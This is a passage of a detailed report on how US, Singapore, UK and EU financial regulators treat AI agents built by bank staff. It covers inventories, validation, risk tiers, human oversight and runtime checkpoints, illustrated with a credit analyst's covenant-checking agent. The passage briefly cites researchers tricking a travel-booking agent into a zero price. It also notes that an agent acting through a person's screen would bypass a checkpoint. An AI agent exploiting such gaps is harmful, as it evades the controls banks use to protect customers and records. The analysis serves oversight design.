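Even a large bank can decline to follow the guidance. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", a general policy that extends beyond models. An OCC regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, bars examiners from criticising a bank for failing to comply with any supervisory guidance, although they may cite guidance to give examples of sound practice.

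The agencies can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of models. If an untested model led a bank into heavy losses, an examiner could object that the bank had acted unsafely and cite SR 26-2 as an example of what a prudent bank does, though ignoring SR 26-2 would not itself be grounds for objection.

### Why agents are outside the guidance

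The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Older kinds of AI remain covered, such as a machine-learning model that predicts which borrowers will default. A bank may therefore have no procedures for an agent that its supplier updated last month, even if it has extensive procedures for a default model that has barely changed in five years.

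The guidance can still affect an agent indirectly. Suppose the credit analyst's agent enters debt ratios in the loan-monitoring system, and the bank's default model uses those ratios as inputs. A model's risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs, so an independent reviewer checking the default model might trace the ratios back to the agent, even if its builder had never declared it. But the reviewer would have to look beyond the database, where a ratio from an agent may look the same as one that a person typed.

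There is a practical case for the exclusion, because the guidance generally assumes that a bank validates a model before first using it. Validating 20,000 agents at two weeks each would take about 1.6 million hours, or a year's work for more than 800 people. Many agents also produce text instead of numbers, and model risk specialists have less experience testing text.

The guidance already lets banks do much less for models they judge immaterial, so this argument is weaker than it looks. A bank may only need to identify such a model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. The agencies could have applied the same approach to agents, which would have given banks a reason to list even small ones.

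*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that responsibility for agents now falls to every existing control function, including procurement, legal, compliance and internal audit. It suggests that banks test whether they could name the person accountable for every agent in their critical processes "without making a phone call first".

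Employee-built agents might do better on this test than central ones, because a platform can record who built each agent. But an accurate record is not enough, because the builder may have moved to another job or may not know that the bank holds her accountable for what a colleague does with her agent.

The agencies did not treat the exclusion as final. In April they said they planned to issue a request for information, a public call for comments, "in the near future". It would cover model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

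### What banks still have to do

The agencies expect a bank to use its own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for tools the guidance excludes. The bank can't leave agents uncontrolled, but it can choose the controls. For example, it could ban agents from writing to the loan-monitoring system, require approval for each entry, or decide that a weekly check is enough.

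Existing laws also apply in full. For example, a lender that refuses a consumer a loan must generally give the specific reasons. If an agent drafted the refusal and gave a plausible reason unrelated to the decision, the bank would be responsible for the false explanation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the November framework, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a violation.

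Many of an agent's likely mistakes break no specific law. If the analyst's agent records a borrower's debt as 3.8 times its earnings when the true figure is 4.2, the bank has a wrong record and may not notice that the borrower has broken a covenant. An examiner would probably need to show that such errors were frequent or serious enough to make the bank's lending unsafe.

### Applying the model guidance to an agent anyway

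A bank can still use principles from the model guidance for AI that the guidance does not cover. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's November framework treats some of these principles as potentially instructive for such AI. Applying several of them would reveal weaknesses in how the analyst built her agent.

The agencies' most demanding expectation is "effective challenge," which means critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. An analyst on a lending team can't provide this for an agent she built. A colleague on another lending team would be more independent but might not have the power to make her change it. Her manager has that power but benefits from the time the agent saves. The bank would probably need someone from risk management who also understands loan agreements.

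An analyst can build an agent in an afternoon and may be relying on it by evening, before anyone else has checked it. When a business need is urgent, the agencies accept that a bank may use a model before validation is complete, if it pays more attention to the model's limitations and sets suitable controls. A bank could treat every new agent this way and limit it to answering questions or writing drafts until someone independent has tested it.

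The test could be simple. The agencies recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and a debt ratio has a correct value to compare against. If a colleague recalculates 59 ratios chosen at random and finds no mistakes, the bank can be about 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 5% of them wrong. To show with the same confidence that it gets fewer than 1% wrong, the colleague would have to check about 300 without finding a mistake. Either result applies only to the kinds of accounts in the sample, and only until the agent changes.

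Understanding why the agent works is much harder, because the bank usually can't inspect the supplier's language model. The agencies recognise that products from outside companies pose this problem, and accept comparing the product with another model as a possible alternative to studying the theory behind it. For the covenant check, the bank could compare the agent's ratios with those from an ordinary spreadsheet.

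Finally, the agencies warn about using a model for a purpose other than its original one. Suppose a colleague borrows the analyst's agent to check loans to property companies, whose agreements define earnings differently. The agent would still produce a ratio for every borrower, but all of them could be wrong. The analyst's tests didn't cover these loans, though her colleague might well assume they did.

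### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (November 4, 2026) announced a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed it, as he had the April bulletin. The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework "with the assistance of SI" and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The analyst uses the drafting version of her agent in roughly the same way.

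SI stands for "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI. The OCC defines it as the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Examiners can use only the first part of this definition to decide whether a program counts as SI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance covers other kinds of AI.

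The OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Almost every suggestion in it is something that a bank "may" or "could" do, but Morrison Foerster adds that it gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. Many banks will probably prepare answers to the points it raises anyway, as with FINRA's advice to brokerages.

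The OCC wants examiners to consider a bank's size and complexity, how autonomous its AI is, and how much harm the AI could do, so community banks should get a lighter review. It also plans to update the framework regularly as technology changes and it receives feedback. This lets the OCC respond to new kinds of agent faster than it could by writing a regulation, but a bank that designs its controls around the current version may soon have to revise them.

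The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. An agent that gets a debt ratio wrong would therefore create a credit risk, and one that leaks a loan file would create an operational risk. People who understand lending would deal with lending mistakes, but a fault affecting many agents at once could show up as small problems in several departments.

In April the agencies called it sound practice to assess models individually and together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. In November, however, the OCC avoided implying that banks must add up their AI risk. Agents that share one supplier's language model seem to need a combined assessment at least as much as traditional models do. The framework allows for one, since it suggests that internal reports may cover concentrations of risk.

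### The six pillars

The framework groups sixteen components into six pillars. The table applies each pillar to the credit analyst's agent. The questions are examples of what an examiner might ask, not the OCC's wording.

| Pillar | What it covers | Possible question about the analyst's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | May it change a borrower's debt limit, or only the ratio? |
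| Risk | The consequences if it is wrong | What would the bank do differently if it missed a broken covenant? |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Whose login does it use? |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Who reads its activity record? |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and carries on | How would the team check covenants if it stopped for a week? |
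| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did someone outside the team last test it? |

Morrison Foerster says that under the first pillar, a bank may record what an agent is for, what it is not for, who may use it, which data it can access and when a person must review or suspend it. For the analyst's agent, this would take about a page. Her written instructions to the agent already contain some of this information, but they may not say what the agent is not for. A bank could have its platform prompt her for the missing details before she shares the agent.

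The oversight pillar is harder to satisfy. The framework suggests that a "complete inventory" and approval at important stages in a system's life may support governance. A bank can't list shadow agents it hasn't found, but it could at least tell an examiner how it searches for them and what its last search found.

The framework also suggests that banks may treat an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker could get in. This would apply to an agent that needs to edit one field but can edit the whole record, like the travel-booking agent that security researchers tricked into setting a price of zero. An examiner could find such a problem by comparing the agent's permissions with its stated purpose, without needing to understand the language model.

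The OCC recommends that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Averages can mislead in lending because loans differ so much in size. If the analyst's agent is right about 99 borrowers and wrong about one, it is 99% accurate, but that one borrower could account for half of the money at risk.

### How much human control

The OCC distinguishes between human-in-the-loop control, which means human approval, and human-on-the-loop control, in which a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and "practical ability to intervene". The right level of control may depend on how serious and reversible the consequences are, how autonomous the agent is, and how much work it does.

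The words "practical ability" would rule out some arrangements that look like supervision. If the analyst's scheduled agent makes 40 entries at 7 a.m. and she arrives at 8:30, she can correct its mistakes but can't prevent them. To put her on the loop, the bank could hold the entries in a queue until 10 a.m., so she could cancel any of them before they reached the official record. The entries would be recorded three hours later, which hardly matters for accounts that arrive once a quarter.

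An agent that makes more entries can do more damage, which is a reason to have a person approve each entry, but more requests also bring approval fatigue. For a high-volume agent, a bank may get better control by requiring approval only for unusual entries, such as a ratio that has moved by more than a fifth since the previous quarter, and testing a random sample of the rest.

### How risky the analyst's agent is

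The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Under this method, a bank may need stronger controls when an agent's failure or misuse could do more harm. The bank may rate an agent by that potential harm, by how much decision-making people have delegated to it, and by how closely they oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less than these factors. In the OCC's example, a simple program authorized to initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

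The four versions of the analyst's agent can be ranked on this basis.

| Version | Consequences of a mistake | What she has handed over | Human oversight | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | A colleague gets a wrong debt limit | Finding a fact | The reader can check it | Lowest |
| Drafting | The bank wrongly queries a borrower's accounts | Comparing figures and choosing words | She reads each draft | Low |
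| Updating | The official record is wrong | Changing the record | Someone approves each entry, if approval is on | Higher |
| Scheduled | Many records are wrong before anyone notices | Deciding what to enter, and acting on it | Possibly only afterwards | Highest |

None of the three criteria depends on whether an employee or an engineer built the agent. This seems right for judging consequences, since a wrong ratio does the same damage either way. But a bank may know much less about how an employee tested an agent, and could reasonably ask for more evidence that the agent's controls work.

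The ranking could easily change with the details. The framework also lists the sensitivity of the data, the agent's permissions and its connections to other systems as possible factors. An answering agent that can search every borrower's confidential files might deserve a higher rating than a scheduled agent that updates one harmless field. Reversibility matters too, and because the analyst can correct a ratio, even her scheduled agent is less dangerous than one that pays out loans. But if colleagues lend more money because of a wrong ratio, correcting it won't bring the money back.

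A rating may also go out of date without anyone noticing. The framework suggests assessing an agent before deployment and again after any material change. The analyst can make such a change with one setting, by turning off human approval for her updating agent, and she may not think to involve the risk department. The platform could be set to block the change until someone has rated the agent again. It could do the same when a builder adds a database, switches the agent to her own login or sets it to run on a schedule.

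The platform could produce most of the rating from these settings. That would be safer than asking builders to rate their own agents, since a low rating means less work for them. But settings can't show how the bank uses the agent's answers, so a person would still have to find out whether a ratio goes into a private note or determines whether a borrower gets another $50 million.

### The dispute over when examiners may step in

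An examiner who finds that a bank has weak control of its agents can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice to management to correct a problem. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and FDIC made such notices harder to issue. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the new standards direct examiners to focus on material financial risks. The agencies contrasted these risks with concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

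This could matter more for employee-built agents than anything in the November framework, because examiners' findings about them would most likely concern process and documentation. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank has 3,000 agents, 400 of them have no current owner, and most have never been tested. If the bank has lost no money, she would need to explain how these gaps could cause material financial harm. She could probably do that for an agent that updates loan records, but would struggle to do it for one that summarises meetings.

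The change protects large banks less than small ones. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that the OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank. The OCC also published its internal policy on these notices for the first time, so banks can now see the standard examiners apply.

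The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop the higher threshold for criticising banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senator warns that it could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of growing AI-enabled risks. The headline suggests that the main worry is cyberattacks, but the argument also applies to banks' own agents, because examiners may have to wait until a weakness has cost a bank money before criticising it.

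JPMorgan's 2012 loss partly supports the senator's argument. The copying and pasting that the bank's reviewers noticed would have looked like a process concern until the losses came. But an examiner applying the new standards might still have been able to object, because the positions were so large that any weakness in measuring their risk was arguably a material financial risk. The standards would make it harder to object to a small agent that few people depend on yet, even though faults would be easiest to fix at that stage.

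The agencies also have a reasonable case. Examiners have limited time, and at a bank with thousands of agents they could spend much of it criticising missing forms. If the bank hired people to complete the forms, its records would improve but its agents might be no safer. Criticism doesn't always work either, as the Bank of England found with banks' spreadsheets.

But a narrower focus on financial risk could lead examiners to neglect harm to customers. The breach at Community Bank seems to have cost its parent company little so far, but customers can't easily replace their Social Security numbers. Examiners can still act if a bank violates privacy law. They have fewer grounds to act if an agent gives customers poor but lawful service, or exposes their data in a way that no specific rule prohibits.

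The OCC says a technology-neutral approach can deal with all of this, and expects banks to operate safely and lawfully whether their technology is old or new. Examiners probably need few new powers to inspect agents, since they can already ask for an inventory, read activity records and question the analyst. Whether that is enough depends on how the OCC and FDIC interpret "material". If the term covers an agent that could plausibly cause a large loss, an examiner could require the bank to fix it before the loss occurs. If she needs evidence that losses are already building up, she may act too late, especially when the agent's mistakes are recorded as ordinary data-entry errors.

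## What regulators expect in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Regulators in Singapore, the UK and the EU all have rules or guidelines broad enough to cover an agent that a credit analyst builds. EU law and Singapore's technology guidelines also specifically cover software that staff build outside the technology department. The UK relies more on holding a named executive accountable for failures. None specifies how much testing a small agent needs, so each firm has to decide.

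### The main documents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on October 7, 2026, after consulting on a draft from November 2025 to January 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 7, 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 7, 2028 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but it can affect how risky MAS considers a firm.

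In the UK, the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out principles for managing model risk. It covers only those banks, mostly larger ones, that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The senior managers regime, which has the force of law, covers nearly all banks and brokerages.

Two binding EU laws are relevant. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has set rules for how banks and investment firms keep their technology secure and running. The AI Act covers all industries, and most of its duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, including credit scoring.

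| Question | Singapore | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the firm list every agent? | The draft called for a list of all AI use | Only if the agent counts as a model, and only at larger banks | DORA requires a list of software, but it is unclear whether each agent needs an entry |
| Who is personally answerable? | The board and senior management | Named senior managers, and staff for their own conduct | The board or its equivalent |
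| What must the firm test before use? | AI, in proportion to its risk | Models, in proportion to their risk | All technology systems, in proportion to how critical they are |
| Does anything apply specifically to tools built by staff? | Yes, in guidelines from 2021 | No general rule | Yes, in rules under DORA |

### Whether every agent needs an entry

MAS's draft called for an accurate and up-to-date inventory of all AI use. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia's financial markets, replied that it was unclear whether several agents on one underlying system would need separate entries. It warned that the inventory could become unmanageable if they did. A bank where 20,000 people build agents on one platform might have one entry or tens of thousands, depending on the answer.

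ASIFMA represents the firms that would have to do the work, and listing the agents would take less work than it implies. If each entry took ten minutes, 20,000 entries would take about 3,300 hours, or just under two people's work for a year. Keeping each agent's listed purpose up to date would be harder, since it can take a builder only a minute to change what an agent does.

ASIFMA suggested recording full details only for higher-risk uses and a minimal set for the rest. That seems a good compromise, because even a short entry lets a bank find an agent when something goes wrong. ASIFMA also asked whether uses that the draft treated lightly, such as summarising research, had to be in the inventory. If they don't, an agent that starts out summarising loan agreements could be missing from the inventory when the team begins relying on it to detect broken covenants.

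The draft made a similar distinction between whole firms. According to Mondaq, firms that use AI as an integrated part of their business processes would need comprehensive controls, while others would need only basic policies. The final guidelines leave each firm to work out how best to meet MAS's expectations, given the nature and scale of its AI use. Firms can also use a handbook that MAS and a group of 24 firms published in March 2026. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes it as a guide to putting AI risk management into practice, with case studies from the firms involved.

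In the UK, the PRA expects a comprehensive inventory of models. Its broad definition of a model covers methods that use statistical or mathematical techniques to turn data into an output, and both the data and the output can be qualitative. A language model that reads a loan agreement and writes an answer could fit this definition. US agencies, by contrast, left agents out of their guidance on models.

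The PRA also expects banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model controls to decision rules or algorithms that are not models but are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions. A covenant spreadsheet with dozens of special adjustments might qualify. This part of SS1/23 concerns deterministic methods, which always give the same output for the same input, whereas an agent can give different outputs. A bank that decides its agents are not models could therefore argue that they fall outside both this part and the part on models, although an examiner would be unlikely to accept that argument for an agent that updates loan records.

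DORA requires banks to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and an inventory of their own technology assets, including software, with a named owner for each. The register would include a bank's contract for Copilot Studio, but the entry would look the same whether staff had built one agent or 20,000. In the inventory, an agent made of written instructions and a few connections could count as a separate asset or just as a setting in Microsoft's product. BBVA, as a Spanish bank, has to decide how to classify its 20,000 custom GPTs. It could reasonably give separate entries only to those that staff use often or that can change records.

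### Who is answerable

MAS expects a firm's board and senior management to oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, which includes setting the firm's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to take). Firms also remain accountable for AI that other companies develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). For example, a bank would still be accountable for a wrong debt ratio if the error came from an update OpenAI made to the model.

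ASIFMA thought the draft's duties for boards were too detailed, and wanted boards to set the strategy and leave daily oversight to committees and managers. It also asked MAS to let firms rely on their parent company's committees. That would avoid duplication at a global bank, but a committee in New York is less likely than a local one to know that a lending team in Singapore has started using an agent in a new way.

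The UK holds individual managers responsible more directly than Singapore or the EU does. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area that a senior manager is responsible for, the regulator can penalise that manager if it proves that they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. SS1/23 adds that a bank should make a senior manager responsible for its overall approach to model risk.

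In 2023 the PRA used these powers to fine Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the UK bank TSB, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly supervised a supplier before the bank moved customers to a new computer system in 2018. The move locked many customers out of their accounts. The move was TSB's largest technology project, so the case gives little idea of what steps would be reasonable for thousands of small agents.

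For the credit analyst's agent, responsibility might belong to the head of lending, the executive in charge of technology or the one in charge of model risk. Their statements of responsibilities should settle this, but may not if the bank wrote them before staff could build agents. The analyst is also answerable, because the regime's conduct rules require almost all staff to act with due skill, care and diligence. Turning off human approval without testing the agent could break that rule.

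Members of Parliament have questioned whether senior managers know enough about what regulators want. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers should have. The FCA, which regulates how firms treat customers, had already ruled out special rules for AI because it considers its existing rules sufficient. Also in January, it began a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, including agents that act for consumers, which raise different problems from agents that a bank's staff build.

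In the EU, DORA makes a firm's board or equivalent management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. National authorities can also penalise individual members of that body. The EU does not generally require written statements like the UK's, so it may be harder to establish which director should have known about an agent.

### What the firm must test before use

A 2024 EU regulation that sets out DORA's details requires firms to test and approve technology systems before using them, with testing that matches how critical each system is. The rule also covers systems that users develop or manage outside the technology function, again according to risk. This fits employee-built agents well, though the rule was probably written with spreadsheets and small databases in mind. Most banks would struggle to show that they meet the testing requirement for every agent.

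The rule does not require the technology department to test each agent by hand. A bank might accept a few trial questions and automatic approval by its platform for an agent that only finds the debt limit in a loan agreement, but it would need much stronger evidence for one that writes to the loan-monitoring system. DORA also requires yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions, so a test at launch would not be enough if the bank decided that covenant monitoring was such a function.

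Singapore has had similar expectations since 2021, when MAS included a section on end-user computing in its technology risk guidelines. Firms should assess the risks of applications that staff develop or acquire, approve them before use and test them properly. They should also control and monitor technology that the IT department does not manage. Under the draft AI guidelines, firms would also test AI for performance, stability, fairness and robustness, and have someone independent validate high-risk systems, according to Fintech News Singapore. They would need a way to deactivate a system and a process for deciding which updates are large enough to require new tests.

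An agent's risk rating determines how much of this applies to it. *Fintech 2026* (Ang and Samynathan, 2026) explains that the draft judged AI on three dimensions, including impact and complexity. ASIFMA objected to the use of complexity, arguing that risk comes from how a firm uses AI and how much it relies on it. The objection is convincing for employee-built agents. They are simple to make, but the language models inside them are extremely complex, so almost every agent would score high on complexity and the score would not help a bank tell them apart.

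ASIFMA also observed that the draft still seemed to rely on assumptions from traditional machine learning. A fairness test, for instance, is better suited to a model that scores thousands of applicants than to an agent that reads one set of accounts. MAS apparently accepts that agents need more thought, because it plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance for them would be useful.

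SS1/23 calls for independent validation of models at larger UK banks, with more effort spent on the more important models. If the analyst's agent is low-risk, a colleague with no stake in it could check it. Neither SS1/23 nor DORA specifies how many test cases to run or what error rate is acceptable.

### Checking each action as the agent runs

In July 2026, Singapore's MAS, together with financial institutions and technology firms, also proposed Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for controlling agents after launch. Its main element is a checkpoint between the agent and the system it would change. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), the checkpoint verifies and records each proposed action before it happens. MAS's reason is that agents increasingly act too fast for people to oversee in practice.

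According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, such as by starting payments or approving credit applications, rather than those that only make recommendations. The analyst's answering and drafting agents would therefore fall outside its main target, while her scheduled agent would clearly fall within it.

Suppose her bank lets the scheduled agent change only the debt ratio, and only for her team's borrowers. It also requires human approval when a ratio has moved by more than a fifth since last quarter. The checkpoint would then handle four proposed entries as follows.

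| Proposed entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise a borrower's debt limit from 4.0 to 4.5 | Blocked, because the agent may not change limits |
| Change a ratio from 2.5 to 3.6 | Held for a person, because it has moved by 44% |
| Change a ratio from 3.7 to 3.8, which is correct | Allowed and recorded |
| Change a ratio from 3.7 to 3.8, when the true figure is 4.2 | Allowed and recorded |

The fourth entry is the most worrying because the borrower has broken its covenant and nobody will notice. A checkpoint can verify that an action is within the agent's limits, but it can't detect that the agent left a loan out of its calculation unless it has another source for the figure. In the simulated banks described earlier, a checkpoint would probably have allowed the payments that had the right total but the wrong shares.

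The checkpoint is still useful for employee-built agents because it doesn't depend on the builder's skill. The bank can write the limits for the loan-monitoring system once, and they will apply to every agent that tries to change the system through the checkpoint, including agents the bank has forgotten about. An agent that reaches the system another way, such as by clicking through the analyst's own screen, would bypass the limits.

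Firms have tested SAFR in payments, wealth management, compliance reviews and other areas, but neither MAS nor the firms appear to have published error rates. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future guidance or expectations. MAS may well return to the idea in its 2027 consultation, but for now banks can choose whether to build checkpoints.

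### When a new use makes an agent high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended use, so an agent can become high-risk without any change to its software. One high-risk use is evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals rather than companies. The Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

The analyst's agent starts outside this category because it checks loans to companies. Suppose a colleague who lends to small businesses uses it to check whether a self-employed plumber can afford a larger loan. A sole trader is legally a natural person, so the agent is now evaluating a person's creditworthiness. The same could happen if it were used to assess a company director who had personally guaranteed a loan. Neither use would necessarily require a change to the agent's instructions, model or access rights.

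The Act exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment, if they pose no significant risk. An agent that copies the plumber's income from a tax return into a form might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and profiling includes automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. An agent that works out whether the plumber can repay would almost certainly be profiling him, even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

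Besides lending, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating workers' performance, which can arise in any department. A manager might build an agent to summarise her team's weekly reports, then use it to compare employees before deciding on promotions.

The Act places much heavier duties on a provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, than on a deployer, which uses one. A firm that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The bank would need a risk management process, technical documentation, evidence of accuracy, automatic logs and a formal assessment that the agent meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the bank can do that assessment itself, but it would take longer than the afternoon spent building the agent.

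As a deployer, the bank would also have to:

- assign oversight to people with the right training and authority
- keep the logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them
- assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use

Banks can meet some of these duties, such as monitoring the system, through the internal controls that financial law already requires. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

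The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from August 2, 2026. After the European Commission proposed a delay, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the date to December 2, 2027. Banks could use the extra time to find out which agents already handle data about individuals. That would be easier than asking every builder to recognise a high-risk use, because a platform can detect when someone connects an agent to personal customers' files. However, this check would miss an employee who uploads the plumber's accounts instead of connecting the agent to those files.

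### What happens to an agent built last week

Suppose three credit analysts, in Frankfurt, London and Singapore, each built the same updating agent last week and told nobody. The agent covers only loans to companies.

The bank in Frankfurt has the clearest legal problem. DORA already applies, and the bank should have tested and approved the agent before the analyst used it. The AI Act adds little, since the agent does not evaluate people. The bank could argue that a light procedure was enough for such a small tool, but having no procedure would be harder to defend.

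In London, if the bank is large enough for SS1/23 and treats the agent as a model, the agent should be in its model inventory and someone independent should have validated it. If not, the main question is whether the responsible senior manager took reasonable steps to control what staff build. Hundreds of undeclared agents might prove that the manager did not, though a single one would not.

In Singapore, the 2021 technology guidelines apply now, but the new AI guidelines do not yet. MAS could criticise the bank for letting an employee use an application that nobody had assessed. From October 2027, it could probably also ask why the agent was missing from the bank's AI inventory.

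Regulators are unlikely to look for these agents. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they fear that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets. The article relies on unnamed sources, but the priority makes sense. Given that priority, a bank will usually be the first to decide whether its controls on small agents are adequate, and a regulator may review the decision only after an agent has caused harm.

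## What many small agents imply for overseeing more autonomous systems

Thousands of employee-built agents could become harder for a bank to oversee as they grow more capable. The argument has four premises: a bank cannot review every agent, model updates change all of them without anyone at the bank deciding to change them, shared parts make them fail together, and people start approving agents' actions out of habit. The evidence on model updates is the strongest. Reviewing the agents is more feasible than it looks, partly because most of them may only read and draft text. The proposed Agent Reliability Profile would put a single enforced limit on every agent on a platform, but it is still a draft that nobody has tested in practice.

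### Whether a bank can review every agent

Suppose a reviewer spends two hours on each agent, reading its instructions, checking its access rights and testing it on a few cases. Reviewing 20,000 agents, one for each of BNY's reported builders, would take 40,000 hours.

| Review | Hours | Full-time staff, at 1,800 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 agents, once a year | 40,000 | 22 |
| All 20,000 agents, four times a year | 160,000 | 89 |
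| All 20,000 agents, within 30 days | 40,000 | 267 for that month |
| 1,000 agents, eight hours each, four times a year | 32,000 | 18 |

Even 89 reviewers would be only about 0.2% of BNY's staff, so a large bank could pay for them. Speed is a bigger problem. If a supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new model, the bank would need 267 people to review every agent in time, and most of them would have little to do afterwards.

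Two hours of review would not give much certainty either. At two minutes each, a reviewer could just get through the sample of 59 debt ratios described earlier. Even if all 59 were correct, that would show only that the credit analyst's agent probably gets fewer than 5% wrong. An agent that changes records in several systems would take much longer to check, so the work of reviewing grows as agents can do more.

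Banks would do best to review selectively, along the lines of the OCC's risk tiers. If one agent in 20 can change something and the bank spends a full day reviewing each of those, as in the last row of the table, 18 people could do the work. But the bank has to know which agents those are, so selective review depends on a platform that detects when a builder gives an agent new powers.

### Model updates that nobody at the bank chose

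Microsoft automatically upgrades agents in Copilot Studio to new models, with notice, but a bank can keep the old model for another 30 days by turning on a setting. According to a Microsoft announcement reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were to move to Sonnet 4.6 from May 30, 2026, after a month in which builders could test the change. Firms could postpone the move once. For an earlier upgrade to GPT-5.2, firms did not need to change any settings, but Microsoft advised them to inform builders and check important workflows, according to the notice in itelio's *Copilot extensibility*.

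So someone at the supplier decides on each update, and the credit analyst may never hear about it unless an administrator passes on the notice.

A new model can be more accurate on average and still get cases wrong that the old one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares models given the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query. Google's Gemini Flash Lite 3.5 agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had graded correctly. If the same rate applied to 200 ratios that the analyst had already checked, about 11 would now be wrong.

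Some updates made results much worse. With one set of instructions, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut agreement with human graders from 56% to 36%. With a different set, the same update raised agreement from 39% to 45%. In a bank where thousands of builders have each written their own instructions, one update could therefore help some agents and harm others.

Retesting only the answers most likely to change would take less work, but these are hard to predict. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in an answer, that would identify which correct answers an update would break. Different signs worked best for different tasks. They studied fairly small, freely downloadable models because measuring the signs requires access to a model's internal workings. A bank that rents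 a model from OpenAI or Anthropic usually lacks that access.

Tools can change too. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that most agents that had learned to use a tool failed after it was silently altered, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. The paper notes that interfaces to Todoist, a to-do list app, already differ on whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. Similarly, an agent that remembered entering debt ratios as multiples could keep doing so after the database switched to percentages.

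A platform makes model updates easier to manage. Copilot Studio has had automated tests for agents, in preview, since October 2025, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2025), and builders could rerun these after each update. If a firm refuses an update, its agents keep making mistakes that the new model would fix. But staff who have used an agent for months may have learned where it goes wrong, and an update makes some of that knowledge useless.

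### Faults that affect many agents at once

Agents on one platform share a language model and other components, such as templates for access rights. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a template that grants too much access, which would pass the same flaw to every agent made from it.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave agents questions with one right and one wrong answer and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 would mean that agents err independently, and 1 that they always err on the same questions. It was 0.68 for agents on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different models. The paper converts this into an effective number of independent agents:

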